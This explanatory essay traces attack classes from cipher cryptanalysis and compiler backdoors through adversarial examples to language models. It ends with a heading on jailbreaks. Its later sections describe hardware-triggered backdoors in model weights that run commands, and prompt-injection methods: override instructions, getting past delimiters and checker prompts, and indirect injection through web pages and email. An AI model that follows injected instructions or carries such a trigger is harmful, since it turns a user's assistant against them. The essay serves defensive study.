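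Wagner, in *The Boomerang Attack*, broke the cipher with about 65,000 messages. The weak point was the averaging. A real user has one key, and for any one key the module turns a given difference into the same new difference every time. The attacker does not know what the new difference is, but can arrange for it to appear twice and cancel:

1. Encrypt two messages that have a chosen difference.
2. Change both encrypted results in the same way, and have the key holder decrypt the changed versions. There are now four messages.
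3. As the decryption runs backwards through the last four rounds, the change often develops identically in both cases, because four rounds are weak. The module then turns it into the same unknown difference in both.
4. These two differences cancel. Halfway through the cipher, the two new messages therefore differ from each other exactly as the two original ones did.
5. The decryption continues through the first four rounds, and the original chosen difference often reappears at the end.

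This happens about once in 1,900 attempts. In an ideal cipher it would almost never happen, so each success gives the attacker information about the key.

Wagner blamed a "folk theorem" among designers, who took a low probability for every difference across the whole cipher as proof that any differential attack must take a lot of work. His counterexamples were the boomerang attack and work by Biham and others showing that attackers can also use a difference that never occurs, by ruling out any key that would produce it. Wagner still thought decorrelation had some value, because without the module an ordinary differential attack would have needed only about 256 messages. He thought that putting a module in every round, as a later cipher did, would probably stop boomerang attacks.

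In *Resistance Against General Iterated Attacks*, Vaudenay describes the guarantee more carefully than the folk theorem did. He says it holds "in our model" for a defined family of attacks, including "some elementary versions" of differential and linear cryptanalysis. As with SQLCHECK, the proof was sound, and the trouble came from readers taking its definition of an attack to include every attack of that general kind.

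### The collision in Flame

Evidence of secret cryptanalysis appeared again in 2012, in a spying program called Flame. Security companies and researchers announced its discovery in May. It was found mainly in Iran and elsewhere in the Middle East, and it spread across local networks by posing as a Windows update. Windows accepted the fake update because it carried what looked like a valid Microsoft signature.

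To sign a file digitally, the signer first uses a hash function to reduce it to a short value, and then signs that value. If two files have the same hash, which is called a collision, a signature on one is also valid for the other. Flame's makers used a collision in MD5, an old hash function. They obtained an ordinary certificate from a Microsoft licensing service that still used MD5, and transferred its signature to a forged certificate that could sign Windows software.

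MD5's weakness was well known. Researchers published the first collisions in 2004. In 2007, a team showed how to take two files with different, freely chosen beginnings and add data that made their hashes match. The following year, that team and four other researchers used the method to forge a certificate that web browsers would trust. These attacks descend from differential cryptanalysis, since they control how the difference between two files develops through the rounds of the hash function.

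Marc Stevens of CWI, a Dutch research institute, had helped develop the public attacks. He analysed Flame's forged certificate and found that its makers had used an unpublished variant. The legitimate certificate it collided with was missing, but he could work from the forged one alone because the collision had left recognisable traces.

Flame showed that skilled cryptanalysts were still working in secret, but it did not reveal a new attack class. The public method would have served the same purpose, and Microsoft could have prevented the forgery by dropping MD5 from its licensing service. The *Washington Post*, citing unnamed Western officials, reported that the United States and Israel had developed Flame together.

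### What silence shows, and whether to keep it

For more than a decade, nobody published an attack on DES much better than trying every key. Biham and Shamir note that the best known shortcut only halved the work. A user who concluded from this that DES was strong would have been right, but the same reasoning would have been wrong for eight-round FEAL before attacks on it appeared. A lack of published attacks is better evidence of strength when many capable people have tried to break a system and would publish if they succeeded. Many capable people had tried to break DES, but some of those who knew most about attacking it worked for organisations that did not publish.

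Disclosure did not fully settle what Coppersmith's team had known. Biham and Shamir asked him whether differential cryptanalysis was the strongest attack on DES that the team had known. He refused to answer, but repeated that he thought DES was still usable.

The case for withholding the method was strongest in the 1970s. A published attack cannot be taken back, other governments were using ciphers that the method might break, and DES users were protected whether or not they knew why. Releasing DES without its rationale also had the unplanned benefit of stimulating public research, because academics tried to reverse-engineer the design or attack it (Vaudenay, 2003).

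However, the protection covered only the cipher that IBM had hardened. Other designers, including Americans, kept producing weak algorithms. Ralph Merkle, an American cryptographer at Xerox, designed the hash function Snefru and in March 1990 offered $1,000 to anyone who could break its simplest version. Biham and Shamir's attack broke it in three minutes on a personal computer. Anyone who had relied on such designs was exposed to the NSA and to any foreign agency that had made the same discovery, though it is not publicly known whether any had.

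Publishing the design rules would also probably not have revealed differential cryptanalysis as quickly as the NSA feared. Hellman and colleagues at Stanford worked out several of the rules from the S-boxes in 1976, and public researchers still took another fourteen years to discover the attack. An official list would have been more complete and drawn more attention to the method. But it would also have let outsiders check the rules, including the one on linearity, which considered output bits only one at a time. Coppersmith recommended a stronger version of that rule for future ciphers in 1994, after Matsui had found linear cryptanalysis.

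## Can reviewing source code show that a program is safe?

Outsiders could study DES because the government had published the whole algorithm. Reviewers can study open-source software in a similar way because anyone can read its source code, the text that programmers write. But a processor runs an executable, a file of machine instructions that a program called a compiler produces from the source. Finding nothing wrong in the source therefore provides little evidence about the executable unless the compiler translated the source faithfully.

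A compiler is also a program, and someone has to compile it. Developers often write a compiler in the language it translates and compile each new version with the previous one. An attacker can exploit this to keep a backdoor in a program whose source code is clean.

### Thompson's compiler

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described this attack in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). He began with a harmless example. In C, \v stands for the vertical tab, which is character number 11 in the standard list. When programmers first add \v to the compiler, they have to write the number 11 in its source. After compiling that version, they can replace the number in the source with \v, because the compiler that translates it already contains the number. Every later executable of the compiler also contains the number 11, but the source does not.

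A backdoor can persist in the same way:

1. The attacker adds code to the compiler's source that recognises the Unix login program. When the compiler translates that program, it makes the login accept a password that the attacker knows, as well as the user's real one. Anyone who read the compiler's source would soon notice this.
2. The attacker adds a second piece of code, which recognises the source of the compiler itself and inserts both additions during compilation.
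3. The attacker compiles this source with the normal compiler and installs the result as the official one.
4. The attacker deletes both additions from the source. Whenever anyone compiles the clean source, the installed compiler puts them back.

The second addition has to insert a full copy of itself. Thompson did this with a known trick, in which a program stores most of its own text as data and prints it twice, first as the data and then as the instructions that follow. The stored text therefore doesn't have to contain itself.

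Thompson tried the attack on another group at Bell Labs. He also altered the disassembler, a tool that displays machine instructions in readable form, so that it hid the backdoor. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, writes that nobody ever detected it. According to thaliaarchi, in *Trusting Trust*, someone noticed that the compiler grew by one byte each time it compiled itself, and accidentally removed the backdoor while fixing this. If so, the growth came from a bug in the attack, and reading the source would still have revealed nothing. Thompson concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" protects people from untrusted code.

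Ken Thompson had read of the compiler backdoor in an Air Force document that he could no longer identify. The document was *Multics Security Evaluation* (1974), a review of the Multics operating system by two Air Force officers, Karger and Schell. They had considered planting backdoors directly in executables, where source reviewers could not see them, but recompiling the system would erase these. Most of the system's core was written in PL/1, and so was the PL/1 compiler. A backdoor in that compiler would survive recompilation because the compiler would insert it into each new version of itself. Karger and Schell estimated that this would cost perhaps five times as much as their other attacks, which they put at under $4,000. They thought a foreign agent would consider even several hundred times as much nominal.

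The report was public, but it described the compiler attack in a few lines, and most people learned of the attack from Thompson ten years later.

### Later attacks on build tools

None of the best-known later cases reproduced Thompson's construction in full. The closest was Induc, a virus that infected installations of the programming language Delphi. It copied the source of a standard library file, added its own code, compiled the result and deleted the altered source. Delphi then included the virus in every program it compiled. When one of these programs ran on another developer's computer, it infected Delphi there too. Because Induc spread through a library and the programs that used it, it did not have to recognise and alter the compiler's own source.

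A reviewer could have read the source of an application infected with the Induc virus, and the original source of the Delphi library, without seeing anything wrong. Aleksandr Alekseev, a Russian programmer, identified Induc in August 2009, after it had been spreading for about a year. Securelist's *A short history of Induc* explains that antivirus programs missed it because it did nothing except spread. It had reached popular applications and even some programs for stealing bank details, whose developers had compiled them with infected copies of Delphi. Lipovský (2011), in *Win32/Induc.C*, found that a more damaging 2011 version downloaded other malicious programs, including one that stole passwords.

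XcodeGhost (2015) also added code during compilation, but did not copy itself into new compilers. Xcode is Apple's tool for building iPhone apps. Its installer was nearly 3 gigabytes and slow to download from Apple in China, so some developers used copies from a Chinese file-sharing service. Someone had added malicious files to these copies, and Xcode linked the files into each app it built. The apps' own source contained no malicious code. Unit 42's *Novel Malware XcodeGhost Modifies Xcode, Infects Apple iOS Apps and Hits App Store* confirmed that two infected apps had passed Apple's review, and a day later Xiao (2015) reported 39, including the messaging app WeChat. Developers could have detected the added files by checking the installer's digital signature.

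In the SolarWinds attack, the intruders altered the source code only while it was being compiled. SolarWinds makes Orion, a network-management product that many US government agencies used. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* describes a program on SolarWinds' build server that waited for Orion to start compiling, then replaced one source file with a version containing a backdoor. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the program restored the original file when the compilation finished. It also included safeguards to stop the build from failing, since an error might have alerted the developers.

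Krebs on Security (2021) reports that the intruders first tested their method by putting harmless code in an update that went to customers in October 2019, and that the real backdoor was in place by February 2020. SolarWinds signed the updates as usual. A reviewer reading the stored source before or after a build would have seen the correct file, so detecting the change required watching the build server or examining the finished program.

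The XZ backdoor (2024) was hidden in XZ, a set of compression tools that many Linux systems include. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, reported that most of the malicious code was in the project's public repository, disguised as compressed test files. The line that activated it appeared only in the release archives, the packaged copies from which Linux distributions build the software. Someone reading the repository would have found two opaque test files but no instruction that used them maliciously. Comparing the archive with the repository would have revealed the extra line. Andres Freund instead found the backdoor after noticing that remote logins were using too much processor time and that a memory-checking tool was reporting errors.

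### Diverse double-compiling

Of these cases, only XZ left evidence in material that reviewers normally read. For the others, someone has to check whether an executable matches its source. Wheeler lists several simple approaches that fail. Comparing a compiler's executable with its source by hand is impractical because modern compilers are too large and change too quickly. Recompiling the compiler with itself doesn't help either, because Thompson's backdoor would reinsert itself. A different compiler would produce different machine code from the same source, and no general method can decide whether two different executables behave identically.

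Diverse double-compiling avoids that last problem. Henry Spencer proposed the idea in a short message in 1998, and Wheeler worked it out in detail. Let *A* be the suspect compiler and *s* its supposed source, and write *c*(*s*, *K*) for the executable that a compiler *K* produces from *s*. In the simplest case, *A*'s developers say that they compiled *s* once with an older compiler and then again with the result. The check has four steps:

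1. Compile *s* with *A*. The result should be identical to *A*. A corrupted compiler can also pass this step, but a failure shows that the testers have not reproduced the original build conditions.
2. Compile *s* with a second, independent compiler *T*. This gives *c*(*s*, *T*), which will probably have very different machine code from *A*.
3. Use that new compiler to compile *s* again, which gives *c*(*s*, *c*(*s*, *T*)).
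4. Compare this final executable with *A*, bit for bit.

The comparison works because *A* and *c*(*s*, *T*) are supposed to be translations of the same source. Two untampered compilers may translate a program that adds 2 and 2 into different instructions, but both versions will print 4. Here the program is a compiler, and its output is an executable. If *A* is untampered, both versions should therefore produce the same executable from *s*. If *A* contains Thompson's additions, it has instructions that appear nowhere in *s*. Compiling *s* with *T* should not add them, so the two outputs will differ.

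Wheeler proved that a match means *A* corresponds to its source if certain assumptions hold. *T* and the computers running the test must not contain anything that would corrupt the result. *T* must also interpret every language feature as *s* requires, and the compiler that *s* describes must always give the same output for the same input. *T* can be slow or lack features that ordinary users need. Wheeler suggests keeping *T* secret, which would make it very hard for an attacker to corrupt it in advance.

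Wheeler applied the method to four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small Lisp compiler with a deliberate backdoor, which the test detected. This contradicted a common belief, which Schneier on Security's *Countering "Trusting Trust"* summed up as "everyone knows that there's no defense". Reviewers must still read the source, because a backdoor written openly into *s* would appear in both executables, and they would still match. But once a compiler passes the test, reviewers can rely on what they read. To defeat the test, an attacker must corrupt both *A* and *T*, and testers can repeat the check with other compilers.

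### Reproducible builds and small starting points

The method needs builds that give the same result every time, and many do not. Wheeler found that organisations often had not recorded enough information to regenerate their own executables. Even a timestamp that the compiler stores in its output can make two builds differ. To make builds reproducible, developers remove or fix such variations, so that anyone with the same source, tools and settings gets an identical file.

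An independent rebuild would probably have exposed the SolarWinds backdoor, because the official program would not have matched one compiled from the stored source on a clean machine. Someone who rebuilt XZ from its release archive would not have found the backdoor this way, because the archive contained the attack. A rebuild also cannot detect Thompson's attack if everyone uses the same corrupted compiler.

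Another approach is to reduce the number of executables people must trust at the start. GNU Guix, a Linux distribution, builds its software from a minimal set of existing executables, using a small C compiler called GNU Mes along the way. Testers then have less machine code to inspect directly, and they can build the larger compilers from source they have read.

In 2019, developers from the Guix, Nix and Debian distributions built Mes with three major versions of GCC. Reproducible Builds' *Reproducible bootstrap of Mes C compiler* (2019) reports that all three versions produced the same Mes executable, and that a different compiler, tcc, later gave the same result. Wheeler (2020) confirmed that this was a real use of diverse double-compiling, though he said the compilers were less diverse than one might like. A backdoor inherited from an early version of GCC could have been in all three versions.

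### Backdoors in model weights

A trained AI model has no readable source that determines its behaviour the way a program's source does. Its developers can publish the training program and data, but the model's behaviour depends on millions or billions of weights. To check those weights as Wheeler checked compilers, someone would have to repeat the training exactly and compare the results.

Testing the finished model is also unreliable, because a model with a backdoor behaves normally under almost all conditions, as Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) points out. Anthropic had already found that several kinds of safety training failed to remove planted backdoors. Inspection can help, since Microsoft identified three measurable signs of a backdoor. However, an attacker may not need to train the model to plant one. In *TrojanMaxxing* (Bagchi, 2026), AI agents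 added backdoors to models that process images and text by editing only the weights. The backdoors worked in 93% to 100% of attempts on content moderation and 78% to 100% on reading text in images, while accuracy on normal inputs held up. Reviewing the original training data would not reveal such a change.

Two other attacks from 2026 disproved the assumption that identical weights behave identically on different hardware. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same three numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Different chips and their software perform these operations in different orders. In *FloatDoor*, Loose, Mächtle and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to amplify the resulting differences into a clear internal signal of which hardware it was running on, then trained it to write insecure code when it detected the target chip.

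On a set of difficult programming tasks, the model wrote vulnerable code 49% of the time when it ran on the target hardware, an NVIDIA A100, and 15.7% of the time on an NVIDIA H200, which represented the auditor's machine. The rate before the second round of training was 11.8%, so an auditor using the H200 would have seen little or no increase. The model's scores on two general tests changed by less than two percentage points.

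In November 2026, the security company CertiK demonstrated a related attack on an AI agent. The attack, described in *Weight2Shell* (2026), relies on numbers so small that some hardware and software treat them as zero. When the researchers doubled 4,096 values of plus or minus 2⁻¹³⁰, an Apple Mac always returned zero, while an Nvidia A100 GPU always gave the right answer. They trained a version of the Qwen model to request a command in response to a particular greeting, then trained another part of the model to suppress that request. The suppression depended on tiny values that survived on the A100 but became zero on the Mac.

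CertiK connected the model to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which had permission to run commands. Codex answered the greeting politely when the model ran on the A100, but when the same model ran on the Mac, it opened the Calculator program, a harmless stand-in for any command an attacker might choose. The weight files had identical cryptographic hashes, and the model's code never checked the name of the device. The Hacker News' *New Weight2Shell Attack Hides AI Backdoors That Activate on Specific Hardware* (2026) reports that the technique could also make a model answer requests it would normally refuse.

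CertiK advises auditing a model on the hardware where it will run. Another option is to disrupt the small differences between hardware. Loose and colleagues tested this on a simpler backdoor that made the model output an invisible marker identifying its hardware. Using more precise 32-bit arithmetic, or removing the smallest 10% of the weights, reduced the marker's accuracy from 100% to below 1%. The 32-bit arithmetic slows the model considerably, and the researchers warn that an attacker who expected these defences might be able to train a backdoor that survives them.

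## Why did high test accuracy not make image classifiers reliable?

Researchers found that an attacker can make an accurate image classifier misjudge a picture by altering the picture slightly. They call the altered picture an adversarial example. Unlike planting a backdoor, this attack doesn't require interfering with the model's training or weights.

### What test accuracy measures

An image classifier is usually a neural network that takes an image's pixel values and calculates a score for each possible label, such as "bus" or "ostrich". Its answer is the label with the highest score. Developers train the network on images that people have already labelled. A loss function measures how wrong each answer is, and training adjusts the weights *θ* step by step to reduce the average loss over the training images *x* and their correct labels *y*:

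minimise over *θ*: the average of loss(*x*, *y*; *θ*)

A network could do well on its training images just by memorising them, so developers hold back some labelled images, the test set, and report the share that the finished network labels correctly. If the test images are typical of those the classifier will later receive, this share is a good estimate of how often it will be right. But nobody chose the test images to cause mistakes, so a classifier with 99% test accuracy could still be wrong about every image that an attacker prepares.

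### The smallest change that alters the answer

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, went looking for mistakes. They took an image *x* that a network *f* labelled correctly, chose a wrong label *l*, and searched for the smallest change *r* that would produce it:

minimise ‖*r*‖ subject to *f*(*x* + *r*) = *l*, with every pixel of *x* + *r* in the valid range

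Here ‖*r*‖ is the overall size of the change. Finding the exact minimum is hard, so they used an optimisation method that repeatedly adjusts the pixels to bring the network closer to the wrong label. It succeeded on every image they tried. Changes that people could hardly see made AlexNet, a leading network of the time, label a range of photographs as ostriches.

Random changes to an image are far less effective at fooling a classifier than deliberate ones. On handwritten digits, random noise that made the images hardly readable still left about half of the answers correct, while deliberate changes about one-sixteenth as large left none correct. A tester who added random noise to the test set would therefore have missed the problem. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples are too improbable to turn up in a test set, yet lie close to virtually every image in it. They compared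 these examples to the rational numbers, which lie arbitrarily close to every point on the number line even though a randomly picked point is almost never rational.

Changes made to fool one network also fooled another some of the time. The team split 60,000 training digits into two halves, trained a network on each, and altered test images to fool the first network. The second network, which had the same design but shared no training images with the first, got 5.9% of the altered images wrong, compared with 2.4% for random noise of the same size. When the team enlarged the changes by about 40% on average, the second network's error rate rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise. An attacker could therefore prepare images on one network and use them against another.

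### Was the attack class new?

Security researchers had studied similar attacks for years, because spammers and malware writers obviously try to evade detection. In 2004, Dalvi and colleagues modelled spam filtering as a game in which the spammer rewrites messages to get past the filter. In 2013, a few months before Szegedy's paper, Biggio and colleagues used similar optimisation to get malicious PDF files past trained detectors. Szegedy's paper cites none of the security work, but *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) cites Biggio's and Szegedy's papers together as the sources on adversarial examples in neural networks.

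Evading a trained classifier was therefore an old idea, but it was unfamiliar to most people who worked on image recognition, where the standard tests involved no opponent. A spammer's changes are usually visible to a reader, whereas the 2013 results showed that an invisible change could give almost any image almost any label, and that the same change would work on a network trained on different data. Few people had expected either result.

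### Many small changes or fragile features?

At first, researchers suspected that deep networks were too irregular, with scores that jumped about between training images. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that the networks were too regular. Suppose that a classifier simply multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker can raise every input that has a positive weight by a small amount *ε* and lower every input that has a negative weight by the same amount. All the effects then point the same way. With *n* inputs and weights of average size *m*, the score moves by

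*ε* × *m* × *n*

Suppose a classifier computes a score by multiplying each of 100,000 inputs by a weight of typical size 0.01 and adding the results. An attacker who changes every input by 0.005, each in the direction that raises the score, can raise it by 0.005 × 0.01 × 100,000 = 5. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.005 is little more than one of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary digital image. Raising the score from −2.5 to 2.5 raises the label's estimated probability from 8% to 92% under the usual logistic function. If the attacker chose the direction of each change at random, most of the effects would cancel and the score would typically move by only about 0.016.

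Deep networks are more complicated than linear models, but their designers deliberately keep them close to linear because this makes them easier to train. On this account, that near-linearity makes them vulnerable. It also suggests a fast attack, which calculates whether raising each pixel would increase or reduce the loss, then moves every pixel by *ε* in the direction that increases it. On a linear classifier that told 3s from 7s, this raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. A deeper network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%, although people could still read them.

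*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputed the assumption that networks are linear around each image. Its measurements showed that networks bend more along the path to an adversarial example than along a random path. This is a good objection to treating the network as a single sum, but many small effects can still add up in a network that bends.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that the cause lies in the data, because images contain faint patterns that help to predict the label but are easy to alter and mean nothing to people. In one experiment, they altered images until a classifier gave a wrong label, then trained a new network on the altered images with those wrong labels. The whole training set looked mislabelled to a person, but the new network did well on ordinary, correctly labelled test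 images, so it must have learned something useful from the alterations. Such patterns would also explain why adversarial examples carry over from one network to another, since networks trained on similar data would learn the same patterns.

Later work has questioned how much this explains. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that if the patterns were as useful as ordinary features, networks should learn good general representations of images from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes attacks that use such patterns from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one set of weights. Both kinds probably exist. Where fragile patterns are the cause, they also raise the classifier's test score, so a network that ignored them would be less accurate on ordinary images.

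### How published defences failed

The most direct defence is adversarial training, which teaches the network to label adversarial examples correctly. Instead of the average loss on the original images, it reduces the average of the worst loss that an attacker can cause with a permitted change *δ*:

minimise over *θ*: the average of [the largest loss(*x* + *δ*, *y*; *θ*) over all permitted *δ*]

Nobody can calculate the largest loss exactly, so developers estimate it by running an attack during training. Goodfellow and colleagues reduced one network's error rate on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9% by training it with the fast attack. But a network trained against a weak attack may still fail against a stronger one.

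Other defences tried to stop the attacker's search. Most attacks rely on the gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the loss. If a defence makes the gradient useless, the search fails and the network appears robust, even though adversarial examples still exist. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven depended on this effect. They broke six of these seven completely and the other partly.

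One attack works on defences that clean up an image before classifying it. The attacker runs the cleaning step but calculates the gradient as if the step had left the image unchanged. Because the cleaned image closely resembles the original, this gradient is accurate enough to guide the search for an image that fools the classifier. Adversarial training did not depend on hiding the gradient, and the best version tested kept 47% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories.

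By 2020, nearly all new defences came with tests against adaptive attacks, which are designed for the specific defence being tested. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose thirteen defences that had passed review at leading conferences and got around all of them using existing techniques. Twelve of the thirteen teams behind the defences agreed that the attacks worked, and the other did not reply. Many of the original tests had reused an attack that had beaten an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one.

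Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody could automate adaptive attacks. Five years later, *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reported that an AI agent broke 13% of a collection of real defences by itself, and that a stronger language model broke 21%. These figures date from March 2025 and probably understate what current models can do.

### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

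Robustness seemed easier to achieve in Go because programs play it far better than people, opponents can make only legal moves, and programs train against themselves, so they always face an adversary. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained a second program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's own training.

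Researchers first trained an attacker that got the Go program KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. This worked only when KataGo did little or no searching ahead, and a simple rule about passing stopped it. They then trained a new attacker against the protected version, and it won by a different strategy, luring KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning usually stayed above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before.

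The attacker played Go badly enough that amateurs could beat it. A Go expert on the team learned its strategy from game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but the team knew of no earlier case of anyone exploiting the weakness. KataGo had learned by playing against itself, and the attacker steered the game into positions that rarely arise in self-play.

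KataGo's developers then started a small share of its training games from ring positions. The original attacker stopped winning, but further training made it effective again. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions and tried a stronger defence, in which attacker and defender took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The results depend on how many positions KataGo examines before each move. At 4,096 positions, it is much stronger than the best human players.

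| KataGo version | Attacker | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (2022) | first ring attack | 4,096 | 97.3% | Wang and colleagues |
| Original (2022) | first ring attack | 10 million | 72% | Wang and colleagues |
| Trained on ring positions (May 2023) | first ring attack | 32 | 0% | Wang and colleagues |
| Trained on ring positions (May 2023) | retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
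| Trained on ring positions (December 2023) | new attack without a ring | 512 | 91% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Trained on more positions (May 2024) | retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
| After nine rounds | last attacker from the rounds | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
| After nine rounds | separately trained ring attack | 512 | 81% | Tseng and colleagues |

The defences made attacks harder, especially when KataGo searched further ahead, but none removed the weakness. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring that a human player would handle as easily as the original. KataGo had learned to defend against the versions it had seen, but not against rings of a different shape. Using a different type of neural network did not help, so Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training is the cause.

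### Measured robustness in 2025 and 2026

RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for image classifiers, tests each model with a standard set of four attacks. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared its 186 entries with ordinary classifiers:

| Test set | Largest change per pixel | Best ordinary model, unaltered images | Most robust model, unaltered images | Most robust model, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
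| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 99.5% | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| ImageNet (1,000 categories) | 4/255 | 91.0% | 78.80% | 62.12% |

This is real progress from 47% in 2018, but the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024. The figures are upper limits, because a better attack could find changes that the standard ones miss. The most robust entries use a method called MeanSparse. *MeanSparse* (2024) reports that accuracy fell further under an attack its developers designed specifically for the method, although the method still gave a clear benefit. The figures also don't cover other kinds of alteration, and training against one kind gives only limited protection against the rest.

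More computing alone is unlikely to close the gap. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) predicts that accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%. People also score about 90% on the attacked images, because the attack changes roughly a tenth of them so much that the original label no longer fits. With the methods of the time, matching human accuracy would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips then available.

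A high robustness score also doesn't mean that a classifier categorizes images as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, generated 1,008 images that made pairs of robust classifiers disagree, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each of the four classifiers matched people's choices about half the time on the images designed to split it from another. The average had to be half because a person who picks one label always agrees with exactly one of the pair, but none of the four did better than the rest. Stronger evidence comes from 17 other robust models that were not used to make the images. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

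Adversarial examples also work on the large commercial models that answer questions about pictures. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, altered photographs of eight well-documented historical events so that publicly available image models would associate them with the words "fake news". They then asked six other models whether the photographs were authentic. Claude Opus 4.6 called them fake 37.5% of the time, GPT-5.4 67.5% and Grok 4.2 97.5%. In another test, they made larger changes to a picture of an acne drug that causes birth defects so that it would resemble a prenatal supplement. Five of the six models tested through their programming interfaces said every time that the drug was safe in pregnancy, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the drug. The researchers used a basic method about ten years old and had no access to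 the models' internals.

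## What attack classes did language models bring?

An attacker usually needs a search program to find the pixel changes that fool an image classifier, but ordinary sentences can be enough to attack a language model. In prompt injection, a model follows an instruction that someone has placed in the data it reads. A jailbreak gets a model to produce something it was trained to refuse for safety reasons.

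### Instructions and data in one sequence

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It estimates how likely each token is to come next. The software running the model picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process. Developers train the model so that the likely continuation of an instruction is text that carries it out.

Suppose a developer builds a translation service that adds each visitor's text to a fixed instruction, "Translate the following text into French," and sends both to a language model. If a visitor types a sentence telling the model to ignore the earlier instruction and write something else, the model receives two conflicting instructions and may follow the second.

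The login page in the SQL example also joined a programmer's text to a visitor's. But SQL's grammar determines which parts of the finished query are commands and which are quoted data, and a prompt in English has nothing equivalent. Developers can put markers around the visitor's text and train the model to disregard instructions between them. But the markers are just more tokens in the sequence, so they make the model less likely to obey the visitor without ruling it out. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes such methods as attempts to overlay a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not have one, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the NCSC published in December 2025.

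### From a private report to a public name

The company Preamble found the prompt injection vulnerability in GPT-3, then OpenAI's best-known language model, while using it to classify text. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), the company emailed OpenAI on 3 May 2022, received a confirmation within 30 minutes and sent more examples the next day. It kept the report private until 22 September.

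By then the attack was already public. On 11 September, Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3 followed instructions in a text instead of translating it, even when the prompt included a warning that the text might contain tricks. The next day the programmer Simon Willison proposed the name "prompt injection", after SQL injection. *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) also showed that an injected sentence could make the model reveal the developer's own prompt, which some companies might want to keep secret.

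People suggested fixes at once, but others soon got around them. Goodside tried putting the visitor's text in quotation marks within a standard data format. Brian Mastenbrook defeated this with text that imitated the end of one translation and the start of another. Others proposed using a second prompt to check for injections, but Marco Buono showed that the injected text could also include an instruction for the checker to report that nothing was wrong.

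### Why there is no parameterised prompt

Willison hoped for a counterpart to the parameterised query that would let developers send instructions and data to the model separately. One version of GPT-3 already accepted them separately but was still vulnerable to instructions in the data, presumably because it processed both together. In April 2023 Willison added that this solution looked "extremely difficult, if not impossible" with the design of language models at the time.

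The difficulty arises because a model has to interpret an email to translate or summarise it, and it uses the same weights and calculations for this as for its instructions. A database can compare a password with a stored value without interpreting it. Developers also cannot simply forbid instructions in the data, because ordinary emails are full of them. A summary should mention a request to send a report by Friday, but an assistant told to deal with the inbox may be supposed to act on it.

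David C considers the comparison with SQL injection dangerous because it encourages developers to expect a similar cure. The article compares a language model to a "confused deputy", a program that an attacker tricks into using its special privileges on the attacker's behalf. Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that language models are "inherently confusable", so the risk will remain.

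### Instructions hidden in web pages and emails

At first, people mostly assumed that the attacker was the person typing, so the danger seemed limited, since someone who sabotages their own translation harms nobody else. But companies had begun to connect models to search engines, email and other programs, so a model could read text from strangers while working for an honest user. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) described how an attacker could plant instructions in such text, and called the attack indirect prompt injection. Web developers had similarly overlooked the danger to honest users before the warnings about cross-site scripting.

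One target was Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which could read the page open in the user's browser. Researchers found that instructions on the page affected the model even when the user couldn't see them. An attacker could also place instructions in an email, in code that other programmers import, or in an image. The injected text could be short and tell the model to fetch longer instructions from elsewhere.

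An attacker who controlled a model could make it recommend a fraudulent website, misrepresent a document or persuade the user to reveal personal information. If the model could send email, it could forward the injected text to other people, whose assistants would then do the same. Sometimes the attacker only had to state a goal, and the model would generate the steps. These demonstrations showed that the attacks were possible on real products, but not how often they would succeed.

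### How jailbreaks differ

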